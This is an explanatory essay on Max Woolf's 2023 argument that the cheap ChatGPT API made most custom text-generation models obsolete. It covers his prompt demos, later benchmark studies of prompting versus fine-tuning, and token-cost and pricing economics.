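# Max Woolf's essay "ChatGPT's API Is So Good and Cheap, It Makes Most Text Generating AI Obsolete"

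## What the essay argued in March 2023

"ChatGPT's API Is So Good and Cheap, It Makes Most Text Generating AI Obsolete" is an essay that Max Woolf published on his personal blog on 8 March 2023. A week earlier, the AI company OpenAI had begun selling access to an API that let other people's software use the language model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot it had opened to the public in late 2022. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text how to continue whatever text it receives. By early 2023 a fair number of companies sold such models or products built on them, and Woolf argued that OpenAI's new offer had made most of these products obsolete. He extended the claim to OpenAI's own products in the subtitle, "Including OpenAI's other text generating AI!"

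The essay declared obsolete a kind of software that Woolf himself made. He was then a data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed, where his projects included AI-generated fake boyfriends and art quizzes, according to The Gradient Podcast's *Max Woolf* (2022). In his free time he wrote open-source tools for people who wanted to train their own text generators. He released one of them, gpt-2-simple, in 2019, when hobbyists had begun retraining OpenAI's GPT-2 model to write poetry or biographies for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Woolf (2019) recalled waiting months for somebody to make that process easier before doing it himself. He later wrote another package, aitextgen, for the same kind of users.

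### Generating text before the launch

An API (application programming interface) lets a program, rather than a person at a website, send text to a model and get text back. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer pays by use. OpenAI bills by the number of tokens, the pieces of words that its models read and write. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) gives a rule of thumb of about 750 English words per 1,000 tokens.

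In 2022, the easiest way for a company to generate text with software was to pay to use GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, through such an API. The company wrote a prompt (the instructions and any examples the model should follow), sent it to the API and put the reply into its own product. Woolf credited the GPT-3 API with making possible Jasper and Copy.ai, two startups that sold AI writing tools. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API* listed Cohere, Hugging Face and Humanloop among OpenAI's competitors.

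A company with a narrow, repetitive task could fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of that task until it does it well. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, from largest to smallest Davinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada, and customers could fine-tune any of them. VentureBeat gave the example of a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on Davinci. The bank could fine-tune Curie or Babbage on its own data and get the same performance on that job at a fraction of the cost, partly because the model is smaller and partly because a fine-tuned model needs a shorter prompt. But someone would first have to collect the examples, run the training and check the result.

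Some companies ran a model in-house, either one they had trained themselves or a free one that anyone could download, such as BLOOM or GPT-J. This gave them the most control but was also the most demanding option. VentureBeat explained that a large model needs dozens or even hundreds of graphics processors, and that engineers have to split the model across them, a process prone to failure.

### From six cents to a fifth of a cent

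The essay opens with a short history of GPT-3's price. When GPT-3 left its test phase in 2021, OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. In August 2022 the company announced a cut to $0.02. In a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, Angela (2022) gave 1 September as the starting date and attributed the cut to models becoming more efficient to run. The cut excluded fine-tuned models, which had cost twice as much per token as the standard ones and afterward cost four to six times as much.

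Woolf considered two cents "enough to run a business on it but still too expensive for casual use". Within months, on 28 November 2022, OpenAI released a better version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, at the same price. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported that it wrote clearer text and handled more complex instructions. In a Reddit post under his usual handle, minimaxir, Woolf attributed the boom in GPT-3 apps to the better model and the lower price arriving close together, because together they made consumer products feasible without a large upfront investment.

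Woolf had guessed that the ChatGPT API would cost about $0.04, double the GPT-3 price. His reasoning was based on price discrimination, in which a seller charges more to customers who are willing to pay more. People thought ChatGPT was much better than GPT-3, and OpenAI would presumably not want to undercut its existing products. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI set the price at $0.002, a twentieth of Woolf's guess.

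The table lists these figures alongside two of OpenAI's prices for fine-tuned models and shows what a million words would cost, assuming 750 words per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Date | Price per 1,000 tokens | A million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 2021 | $0.06 | $80 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | from 1 September 2022 | $0.02 | about $27 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (the ChatGPT API) | from 1 March 2023 | $0.002 | about $2.70 |
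| Babbage, fine-tuned | March 2023 | $0.0024 | $3.20 |
| Davinci, fine-tuned | March 2023 | $0.12 | $160 |

### What OpenAI announced

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, also covered a speech-to-text model, but the text model drew most of the attention. OpenAI described the text model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". It said that unspecified "system-wide optimizations" had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December, and that it was passing on the savings. It also recommended the model for many non-chat tasks and reported that early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

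Several well-known companies were adding OpenAI's general model to their existing services. Snap had put a chatbot called My AI into the paid version of Snapchat. Instacart planned a feature to answer questions about food and turn the answers into a shopping list, and Shopify used the model for a shopping assistant. The study site Quizlet, a GPT-3 customer for three years, was building a tutor. Its chief executive, Lex Bayer, said in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (Kahn, 2023) that Quizlet limited the tutor's answers largely to question sets its users had uploaded, which made the tutor less likely to invent things.

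OpenAI offered heavy users dedicated instances, which are computing capacity reserved for one customer. The customer pays by the period instead of by the token and can keep using a particular version of the model. OpenAI thought this could make sense above roughly 450 million tokens a day, which would cost $900 a day at the ordinary rate. The company also promised to stop training its models on what customers sent through the API unless they agreed, and it dropped the review that apps had to pass before launch.

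The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to a whole conversation, is important to the essay. Older GPT models took in a single block of text, but the new one took a series of messages, and a developer could place a system prompt ahead of them. On the ChatGPT website, OpenAI wrote these instructions itself, including one to answer as concisely as possible. Through the API, a developer could replace them with a character to play, a list of permitted answers or a format to follow. Woolf explained in a later post that limits such as a maximum of 30 words tend to work better in the system prompt than in the user's message. OpenAI's documentation, which a user quoted in the forum thread *The role of system prompts*, warned that the first version, in March 2023, did not always give system messages much weight. Woolf mentioned the warning and invited readers to judge from his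 examples.

### The argument step by step

Woolf had the core of the argument within days of the launch. In the Reddit post he called the price "a massive, massive deal" and wrote that a much better model at a tenth of the cost might beat the models that companies fine-tuned in-house. Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #20*, a newsletter of 5 March, quoted the same remarks from the discussion site Hacker News. The essay added his own trials of the API and drew out the consequences. Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

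1. The model in the API is as good as ChatGPT and can stand in for GPT-3. Because OpenAI had not explained how it made the model so cheap, Woolf wanted to be sure that API customers were not getting something weaker than the website offered. After using it he pronounced the output "the real deal". Developers on GPT-3 could switch by sending their requests to a different address, he wrote, although companies that depended on GPT-3's particular habits would not find it a perfect replacement.

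2. It costs a tenth as much as the best GPT-3 model. Woolf put the true figure a little lower still, because ChatGPT cuts text into about 10% fewer tokens. It also costs less than a fine-tuned babbage, at $0.0020 against $0.0024 per 1,000 tokens. Woolf had used babbage for a tool that improved the titles of blog posts, and he expected ChatGPT to produce more interesting results.

3. An hour of writing prompts replaces days or weeks of custom work. Woolf made a chatbot that imitates a video-game villain, a classifier of emotions and a generator of trading cards, and he reported spending one hour on each prompt. A skilled machine-learning practitioner, by his estimate, could need days or even weeks to build a mere prototype of such things.

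4. A business should therefore start with ChatGPT, and move to a system of its own later if it must.

5. Since most customers will do so, most other text-generating products lose their niche.

The comparison with babbage is more surprising than a new model displacing an older one that cost ten times as much. People fine-tuned small models because the low running costs made up for the work of collecting examples and training. Once the big general model was cheaper to run as well, only better output could justify that work, and Woolf doubted that custom training still delivered it. He had already found that GPT-3 with the right prompt could do much better at specialised writing than a custom model, and could also handle requests unlike anything in the custom model's training examples. He now added that the ChatGPT API brought the cost down to about that of hosting a small model.

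Woolf advised companies to start with ChatGPT because they risked little by trying it. A failed prompt would waste an hour, and a company that outgrew the API could still build something of its own, with a clearer idea of what it needed. He found any other starting point "very hard to economically justify" and believed OpenAI was counting on that. He did not envy startups whose main business was generating text.

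Woolf also saw no niche left for OpenAI's other text products. The ChatGPT API was cheaper than GPT-3 and its fine-tuned variants. It was also a better deal than ChatGPT Plus, the $20 monthly subscription whose main attraction was faster and more reliable access to the website. Through the API, $20 bought 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, far more than anyone is likely to use in a month of typing into a chat window. Woolf wondered whether ChatGPT marked a change of direction for OpenAI. He could only guess why the company would undercut itself, and suggested that the API was a loss leader, a product sold below cost to win customers or keep out competitors.

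### Why "most" and not "all"

The essay names four situations in which a company might still benefit from training its own language model, all of which arise from relying on someone else's service.

A product that sends every request to OpenAI stops working when OpenAI's service goes down. Woolf noted that ChatGPT had been failing more often recently, and OpenAI admitted in its launch announcement that its uptime over the previous two months had not met its own expectations. OpenAI's *Elevated latency + error rate on text-davinci-003* (2023) records a similar problem with the GPT-3 API, a partial outage on 5 January that lasted nearly three hours.

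OpenAI set the price and could raise it at any time. A company that had budgeted for a fifth of a cent would then have to pay more or switch providers.

The model's training data also ended in September 2021, so it included nothing from the eighteen months before the launch. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, confirms the date.

Finally, Woolf wrote that OpenAI's content filters might be too strict for some uses. He gave no examples, but legitimate customers who write crime fiction or moderate abusive posts need a model that can handle unpleasant text.

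Woolf still advised starting with the ChatGPT API. He treated these four points as reasons to leave it later, and he expected OpenAI's dedicated instances to make it more attractive to large companies in the meantime.

### Side predictions

Apart from his main argument, Woolf expected nearly every consumer technology company to add ChatGPT to something, if only to look up to date to investors, and thought most people outside the industry would be surprised by the chatbots about to appear in their favourite apps. He suspected that students who cheated on essays would share system prompts that disguised ChatGPT's stiff academic voice, and he told readers not to trust any tool that claimed to detect AI writing. He thought prompt writing would matter more than ever, but that "Prompt Engineer" would not last as a job title, because writers and lawyers are at least as pedantic as engineers and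 could do the work themselves. Two years later, Woolf wrote that the title had "turned out to be a meme", mostly because employers had come to expect the skill of anyone who used language models seriously.

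## Could a prompted ChatGPT replace a custom-trained model?

Woolf claimed that an hour of prompt writing could replace days or weeks of custom work. He supported this with three small programs he wrote in the week after the API's launch, and he published the code for all three so that readers could check he had not cherry-picked the results. Two of the programs, a chatbot and a trading-card generator, write new text, and the third classifies existing text by emotion. Later studies have mostly measured classification, although the essay's title is about generating text.

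### Three prompts, an hour each

The chatbot imitates GLaDOS, the murderous artificial intelligence in the video game *Portal*. Its system prompt assigns the model that role and gives it three rules to follow on pain of death: speak in a flat, terse voice, never admit to being an AI language model, and never refuse a question. The prompt also instructs the model to greet the user sarcastically, respond with mockery whenever the user brings up race or gender, and end the conversation with a fixed marker if the user becomes annoying.

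The rest of the program is a loop. The API keeps no memory between requests, so each time the user types something, the program sends the system prompt and the conversation so far, prints the reply and waits. When the marker appears in a reply, the conversation is over. Only the opening of the prompt concerns GLaDOS, and Woolf pointed out that anyone could swap in another character. Fine-tuning a model for the same job would have required him to collect dialogue first.

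Woolf meant the emotion classifier to be harder than the usual test of whether a text is positive or negative. His prompt lists eight labels: happy, sad, angry, tired, and a "very" version of each. It includes no worked examples, which makes the classifier zero-shot. A chat model might answer with a whole sentence or a label not on the list, so Woolf restricted its answers with an API setting called logit bias.

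Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit *z* has a probability of *e*^*z* divided by the sum of *e*^*z* over all tokens. Logit bias adds a number to the logits of tokens the developer chooses. A large enough bonus for the words on Woolf's list makes all other words practically impossible. If every listed word gets the same bonus, their relative odds stay the same, because the bonus cancels out. The setting therefore keeps the answer on the list but does not make the model better at choosing the right label.

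The third program invents cards for the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering, which was why Woolf had taken up text generation years before. He put one real card into the system prompt as JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields so that other software can read them. The fields included the card's name, cost, type, rules text and rarity. He told the model to follow that format and not to explain the card, since ChatGPT tends to add commentary and every extra word takes time and costs money. Users could then ask for a card based on Darth Vader, or for ten that combined SpongeBob with ancient Rome, and get back JSON that a program could lay out as cards.

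Woolf had spent the previous month, and a good deal of money, training his own card model, and he wanted to know whether ChatGPT would beat it. That model was very probably *magic-the-gathering-flan-t5-xl* (2023), which he uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as minimaxir on 25 February, four days before the API launch. It adapts Flan-T5-XL, a free Google model, by a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, in this case only 37.9 MB. An earlier and much smaller card model of Woolf's, *magic-the-gathering*, needed eight hours of training on about 22,000 cards, each written out in ten different arrangements, whereas ChatGPT needed one card.

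Woolf's samples leave little doubt that an hour was enough to get each program working, but they don't show how often the programs fail. The essay doesn't report the emotion classifier's accuracy on labelled text, and Woolf never reported whether ChatGPT's cards were better than those from the model he had just paid to train.

### When the JSON breaks

In July 2023 Woolf described having more trouble with the same API. BuzzFeed had asked him to build a chatbot for its food brand, Tasty, that could talk with users and suggest recipes. He tried LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to search and other tools. After a week with its documentation he had made no progress, and he eventually considered a month of work wasted.

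Woolf illustrated the problem with a small demonstration that searched 1,000 recipes. LangChain required the model to reply in JSON, with one field naming an action, such as searching the recipes or answering the user, and another holding the text to pass on. It specified this format in the prompt and, in Woolf's words, was "just hoping everything goes well". When he added a system prompt that made the bot talk like a whimsical television chef, the model answered in cheerful prose and the program stopped with an error. Without that system prompt, the bot found recipes but sounded dull.

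The card generator depended on the same hope. Someone experimenting in a notebook can rerun a failed request, but in a product the customer sees the failure. Woolf blamed LangChain rather than OpenAI's model for the bot's problems, with good reason, because the conversations improved at once when his team went back to a simpler set-up. BuzzFeed released the bot as Botatouille in Tasty's iPhone app, so the prompted model did become a product, though it took far more than an hour.

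OpenAI later made the output format much more reliable. JSON mode, introduced in November 2023, ensured that a completed reply would be valid JSON. Structured Outputs followed in August 2024 and also enforced the fields a developer specified. It works a little like a logit bias that changes with every token, excluding any token that would break the format. A Magic card produced this way will have all its fields, but its rules may still make no sense.

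### The blog-title classifier

The essay's argument is harder to apply to a tool that Woolf built in August 2022 to improve his blog post titles. The tool used GPT-3 to suggest up to six alternatives to a title, and a fine-tuned babbage model to estimate how likely each one was to do well on Hacker News.

Woolf trained the babbage model on about 55,000 titles of Hacker News submissions, half of them "good" (at least 100 points from the site's users) and half "bad" (fewer than 100). Training cost $2. The model classified 63% of titles correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It also returned a log-probability with each answer, which Woolf converted into an ordinary probability. For example, one of his titles was classified as "bad" with a log-probability of −0.3465. Since *e*^−0.3465 is about 0.707, its chance of being good was roughly 29%. The tool ranked the suggested titles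 by their chance of being good.

ChatGPT could easily have taken over the suggestions, and Woolf's remark that it would probably write more interesting output than babbage makes sense there. It could not have taken over the ranking as easily, because the ranking needs a probability and the gpt-3.5-turbo API did not return token probabilities until the end of 2023. A developer could ask the model for a score out of 100, but that score would not be calibrated to how often similar titles had succeeded.

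The difficulty has not gone away entirely. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) notes that small fine-tuned classifiers give a probability for every label, which their owners can check and adjust. Commercial APIs typically return only the answer, or a provider's own likelihood figure that may not be comparable between model versions.

Still, 63% is low, and a prompted model might have exceeded it, but Woolf did not test one. The babbage model estimated that his post about the tool had a 20.8% chance of success, but the post received more than 200 points.

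### Sorting text into categories

Most of these comparisons use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For each label, precision is how often the model is right when it assigns the label, and recall is how often it assigns the label to texts that should have it. Researchers often average the F1 scores over all labels, giving rare labels as much weight as common ones, and call the result macro F1. A model that always picks the most common label can have high accuracy, but its macro F1 will be low.

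In *ChatGPT* (2023), Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues tested the chatbot on 25 language tasks, beginning before it had an official API. ChatGPT scored lower than the best specialised model on every task, averaging 56.5% against 73.7%. It had the most difficulty with emotion tasks such as GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 possible labels, where it scored 25.6% and the specialised model scored 52.8%. Without the eight emotion-related tasks, the averages were closer, at 69.7% for ChatGPT and 80.0% for the specialised models.

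Woolf's logit bias would have prevented some of the failures. ChatGPT once answered "determination", which was not among the 28 emotions, and on four tasks Kocoń and colleagues had to clean up more than 15% of the answers by hand. But they left answers such as "determination" out of the scores, so the gap mostly reflects wrong choices from the list. Better prompts sometimes helped. When the team tried new wordings through the official API, the score for sentiment in Polish reviews rose by up to 14.8 percentage points, which suggests that an hour of work on the prompt can improve results a lot. Even then, ChatGPT scored well below the specialised model.

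*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with models such as RoBERTa, which is free and small enough for ordinary users to fine-tune. GPT-3.5 classified *New York Times* passages about the US economy as positive or negative with 82% accuracy, GPT-4 with 87% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa with 92%. The gap was far larger for tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, where the best fine-tuned model identified supporters and opponents with 94% accuracy and the prompted models with between 53% and 61%.

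Their results for detecting anger in German political texts warrant more caution. The prompted models scored between 15% and 20% on a yes-or-no question. Reversing all of GPT-3.5's answers would have made it right 85% of the time, so a mix-up in the labels or the prompts seems a likelier explanation than a failure to recognise anger. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the very low scores for the tweets.

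Bucher and Martini also found that 200 to 500 labelled examples were usually enough for the fine-tuned model. At a minute each, 500 labels take a little over eight hours, so Woolf's "days or even weeks" may overstate the work for a simple classifier, at least for somebody with a ready-made training tool like the one Bucher and Martini released. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024), by other researchers, found a similar gap in accuracy across 16 datasets, where prompted models including GPT-3.5-Turbo did considerably worse than smaller ones fine-tuned on all the training data.

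The trade-off between accuracy and cost is clearest in a test at Walmart. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted 10,000 survey answers into 16 topics. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 79% without examples and 83% with the best prompts. A RoBERTa model trained on 21,000 labelled answers reached 96%. But GPT-3.5 cost $16, while the researchers valued the human labelling behind RoBERTa at about $11,000. At those rates, ignoring the cost of running RoBERTa, a company would have to process almost seven million answers to recover the cost of the labelling.

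GPT-3.5's mistakes often came from not following Walmart's own categories. For example, it filed the one-word answer "snack" under "no complaint", while Walmart classified it under "benefits". It also sometimes returned no usable output. Sending many survey answers in one request saved money, but the failure rate rose from 2.9% with ten answers per request to 41.5% with fifty.

The best system used both models. RoBERTa classified every answer, and GPT-3.5 rechecked only those where RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. This raised F1 to 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every answer to GPT-3.5. It depends on RoBERTa returning a probability, as Woolf's title tool had depended on babbage returning one. It also fits his advice fairly well, since a company could start with the API and train its own model once it had enough work to justify labeling the training data.

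Newer models have narrowed the gap but haven't closed it everywhere. Valdes Gonzalez compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both much stronger than GPT-3.5, with three small fine-tuned models. The table gives the best macro F1 for each group, in percent.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Labelled training examples | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 25,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 |
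| SST-2 | whether a short phrase is positive | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News | which of 4 topics a news story covers | 120,000 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| DBPedia | which of 14 categories an entry belongs to | 560,000 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Few companies have this many labelled examples, so the prompted results are more impressive than they appear from the small differences. But the fine-tuned models were more than 20 times cheaper to run on every dataset.

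Prompting also does best on sentiment in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025). Most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on that task, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model Woolf was writing about, was one of two that consistently fell short. On sentiment, his claim was premature, but it has come true for later models. Most prompted models did worse than fine-tuned ones at identifying a text's genre or topic.

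A likely reason is that people roughly agree on what "positive" means, whereas the meaning of a genre or survey topic depends on what the people who drew up the list decided. Training examples convey those decisions better than a short prompt does. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), researchers sorted Germans' explanations of why they took part in a survey. Fine-tuning a GPT model on labelled answers raised its macro F1 to 0.87, 16 points higher than with a few examples in the prompt. Much of the gain came from categories for answers without real content, which each research team defines for itself. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports a similar advantage in political science, where small fine-tuned models beat Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3.

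*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), however, reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on when prompting or fine-tuning is better, perhaps because many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one of its examples, a prompted GPT-4o mini did about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-4o on a sentiment task. Stronger models released since these tests may also need less help with unfamiliar categories.

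### Writing new text

These scores don't show whether the ChatGPT API made other text generators obsolete. Kocoń and colleagues ignored the style and richness of ChatGPT's answers because they wanted to test analysis. They also cite earlier OpenAI research suggesting that analysis was a minor use of the API, since only 18% of customers had used GPT-3 for the standard language-processing tasks that benchmarks tend to cover. In the same research, people strongly preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 retrained with human feedback, even though it did worse than specialised models on public benchmarks. Customers can therefore prefer a model for writing even if it does worse than specialised models on most of the tests described above.

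Woolf's card generator suggests why. His small GPT-2 model was trained on Magic cards, so it had little relevant training data when somebody asked for SpongeBob in ancient Rome. ChatGPT had been trained on a vast range of text and needed only to be shown the format. This advantage is greatest for requests that nobody foresaw when collecting the training data, and users of writing tools often make such requests. It is much less clear whether ChatGPT also wrote better rules for ordinary cards.

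A hobbyist project has since measured part of that problem. In *dragon*, Tagashy fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to turn short descriptions of Magic cards into a formal language for the game's rules, then tested it on 5,051 unseen cards. The output was well formed 97.9% of the time but exactly matched the correct version only 67.3% of the time. The figures for *wyrmling*, a much smaller model that the project trained from scratch, were 91.6% and 45.6%. The project didn't test a prompted model. Exact matching also works only because each description belongs to an existing card. There is no correct Darth Vader card to compare with ChatGPT's, so a fair comparison with Woolf's own model would need Magic players to rate cards from both without knowing which model made them.

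## Was the price as low as it looked, and could it last?

Woolf compared ChatGPT and a fine-tuned babbage by their prices per 1,000 tokens, but a customer cares about the cost of a finished job, and a prompted model uses more tokens than a fine-tuned one for the same job. The customer has to send ChatGPT its instructions with every request, and OpenAI charges for them each time, whereas a fine-tuned babbage needs only the text to work on.

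### The cost of repeating the instructions

Suppose a job involves *n* tokens of text, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, plus *s* tokens of instructions. Babbage processes only the text, at $0.0024 per 1,000 tokens. ChatGPT processes the text and the instructions at $0.0020, though it cuts them into about 10% fewer tokens. ChatGPT is therefore cheaper only if

0.9 × (*n* + *s*) × 0.0020 < 0.0024 × *n*

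This simplifies to 0.0018*s* < 0.0006*n*, or *s* < *n*/3. The instructions have to be less than a third as long as the text.

A blog title like those Woolf's classifier scored is about 20 tokens long, which leaves room for six tokens of instructions, or four to five words. A more realistic prompt might take 80 tokens, about as long as the one Woolf wrote for his emotion classifier. ChatGPT would then process 90 tokens per title, and a million titles would cost $180, compared with $48 for Babbage.

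The instructions add little to the cost of generating long texts. If the same 80 tokens of instructions produce a 1,000-token article, a thousand articles cost $1.94 with ChatGPT and $2.40 with babbage, a saving of 19%. The saving approaches 25% as the articles get longer.

Woolf's trading-card generator costs more to run on ChatGPT than on babbage when it makes one card at a time, because its prompt, which contains instructions and a complete example card, is longer than the card it produces. When one request produces ten cards, they share the prompt, and ChatGPT becomes cheaper than babbage. Sharing a prompt this way carries a risk, though. Researchers at Walmart found that more requests failed when they put more survey answers into each one.

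So Woolf's price comparison holds for writing but not for sorting short texts. But the sums are small, which makes his point about labour stronger than his point about token prices. ChatGPT costs $132 more than babbage per million titles. If a day of an engineer's time costs $500, a company that spends one day on fine-tuning has to process about 3.8 million titles to get its money back.

### What $20 bought

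Repetition also makes long chats expensive, because the customer pays for the whole conversation again with each new message. Take a chat of 20 turns in which each question and its answer come to 200 tokens. The first turn uses 200 tokens, the second 400 and the twentieth 4,000, so the total is

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 200 × 210 = 42,000 tokens

The conversation itself is 4,000 tokens long. At the launch price it cost 8.4 cents, so the $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus would have bought about 238 such chats, or eight a day. Woolf was right that $20 paid for 10 million tokens, but those 238 chats contain less than a million tokens of conversation.

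A commenter in the Reddit thread that Woolf had started as minimaxir raised the problem of resending the conversation history, and expected it to hugely increase the volume OpenAI could bill for. Another replied that chatbots built on GPT-3 had always needed to do this, at ten times the price. Resending therefore weakens the price comparison with the subscription, but not the one with GPT-3.

Even there, Woolf's conclusion holds for most people. The model could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, so a program had to drop or shorten old messages beyond that point. This capped the cost of a turn at about 0.8 cents. At that rate, $20 bought 2,500 turns, or more than 80 a day for a month.

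The subscription did come with a finished website, whereas an API customer needed a program to chat through. On 14 March 2023, six days after the essay, OpenAI also released GPT-4, a much stronger model than gpt-3.5-turbo, and gave Plus subscribers access to it.

### Loss leader or real saving?

Woolf could not see how OpenAI would make money at $0.002. In a Hacker News comment that Romero quoted, he wondered whether the price was a "loss-leader to lock out competitors before they even get off the ground". In the essay, he named Anthropic and Google's Bard as competitors.

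OpenAI attributed the low price to a 90% cut in ChatGPT's running costs since December. MarTech's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT API at very low prices* treated a saving that large in under three months as revolutionary, if it was real. OpenAI did not publish the cost it started from, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show whether the new price covered the running costs. If the original cost was high enough, OpenAI could still lose money on each request after the cut.

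The software developer Simon Willison (2023) was also struck by the price. His *ChatGPT's API is So Good and Cheap* linked to Woolf's essay three days after it appeared and described the API's "quite frankly weird economics". The technology site Ars Technica asked whether prices had begun to collapse, in an article that also circulated in a reworded copy, Kowatek's *Has the generative AI pricing collapse already started?*. The article estimated that Jasper, an AI writing startup, paid OpenAI about 8 cents to have Davinci write six 500-word blog posts. At the new rate, they would cost less than a cent.

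The sharpest disagreement was in Woolf's Reddit thread, where one commenter compared OpenAI to a restaurant that gives away food until its neighbours go bankrupt and then raises its prices, a strategy economists call predatory pricing. The same person recalled that Google had sold access to its maps cheaply until nobody competed, then raised the price by 1,400%. Another commenter was sure that electricity alone cost more than OpenAI was charging, and predicted a price rise in "1 or 2 months".

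Electricity could hardly have cost OpenAI as much as the $0.002 it charged for 1,000 tokens. A graphics processor that draws 400 watts uses 5.6 cents of electricity an hour at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, $0.002 would run one processor for about two minutes, or a server with eight of them for 16 seconds, and such a server produces text for many customers at once. The processors cost far more than their electricity, as a third commenter pointed out.

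Those who believed in real savings suggested three main sources:

- **Quantization** stores each of a model's parameters with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The model then takes up less memory and needs fewer processors, usually with little loss of quality.
- **Memory-efficient attention** changes how a model compares each token with the others in a text. The ordinary method stores a table of all these comparisons, which grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, works through the table in pieces and never stores the whole, so a processor has room for more requests at a time.
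- **A smaller model** needs less calculation for every token. Research on a model called Chinchilla had shown that developers could match the quality of very large models with smaller ones by training them on more text. One commenter thought that this could have made ChatGPT at least four times smaller than Davinci.

A user named LetterRip estimated that quantization would cut the hardware needed by 70% and triple the speed, reducing the cost to a tenth (0.3 ÷ 3). Memory-efficient attention would also let each processor handle ten to twenty times as many requests at once, bringing the cost down to about 1% of the original. If these estimates were right, OpenAI had cut its price much less than its costs.

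That estimate is probably too optimistic. Woolf replied that OpenAI had likely been using some of these techniques already. LetterRip answered that GPT-3's price dated from 2020, before either technique was ready. But OpenAI had since cut that price to a third and attributed the cut to efficiency, so it may already have passed on part of the saving. Another commenter doubted that FlashAttention helped much when a model writes one token at a time. Still, a tenfold price cut doesn't require a hundredfold saving, and by LetterRip's figures, quantization alone would have saved enough.

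Predatory pricing works only if competitors disappear and customers cannot leave, and both conditions looked doubtful. One commenter objected that two months of low prices would not hurt well-funded rivals, and that even several years might not be enough to keep out Google. A developer who used the API expected switching to a competitor to be very easy. Woolf observed that GPT-3 customers could move to ChatGPT by changing an API address, and moving to another company's model would not take much more effort.

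The two explanations are also compatible. One participant imagined a company spending $100 million on engineering that makes its models ten times cheaper to run. Its low price would cover its costs and still shut out competitors who couldn't afford the same engineering. Romero asked why OpenAI had not charged $0.005, which would still have been a quarter of the old price. He thought the company was giving up profit to stay ahead, and could afford to because of its funding from Microsoft.

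### How large was gpt-3.5-turbo?

OpenAI did not publish the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, but *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) later concluded that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion, 25 times as many. The total for gpt-3.5-turbo could be higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

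A rough calculation shows why the model's size matters. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 175 billion parameters needs 350 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre processor at the time, can perform at most 312 trillion a second. If it runs at 30% of that rate and costs $2 an hour to rent, the 1,000 tokens take 3.7 seconds and cost about $0.002, which is what OpenAI charged. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

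Processors often work much less efficiently than this when they generate text. At 3% of the maximum speed, the large model would cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens to run and the small one $0.0008. OpenAI would lose heavily on the large model and profit from the small one.

This makes a real saving much more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the launch price covered OpenAI's costs. Finlayson and colleagues tested a version from early 2024 and noted that the model's size might have changed. The March 2023 version may have been larger, and OpenAI was charging much less by the time of the test.

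### Prices after March 2023

The price rise that the Reddit commenter expected within two months never came. In June 2023 OpenAI began to price gpt-3.5-turbo's input (the text sent to the model) separately from its output (the text it generates), cutting the input price by a quarter and leaving the output price unchanged. OpenAI made two more cuts by early 2024, and in July 2024 it introduced GPT-4o mini, a better model at less than half the price. *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's per-token prices fell by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024.

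The table lists OpenAI's small, cheap models from the launch to late 2026. Its last column gives the cost of the 20-turn chat described above, assuming that half of each turn is the model's answer. The chat then uses 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 20-turn chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 8.4 cents |
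| gpt-3.5-turbo | June 2023 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 6.4 cents |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | November 2023 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 4.4 cents |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | early 2024 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 2.3 cents |
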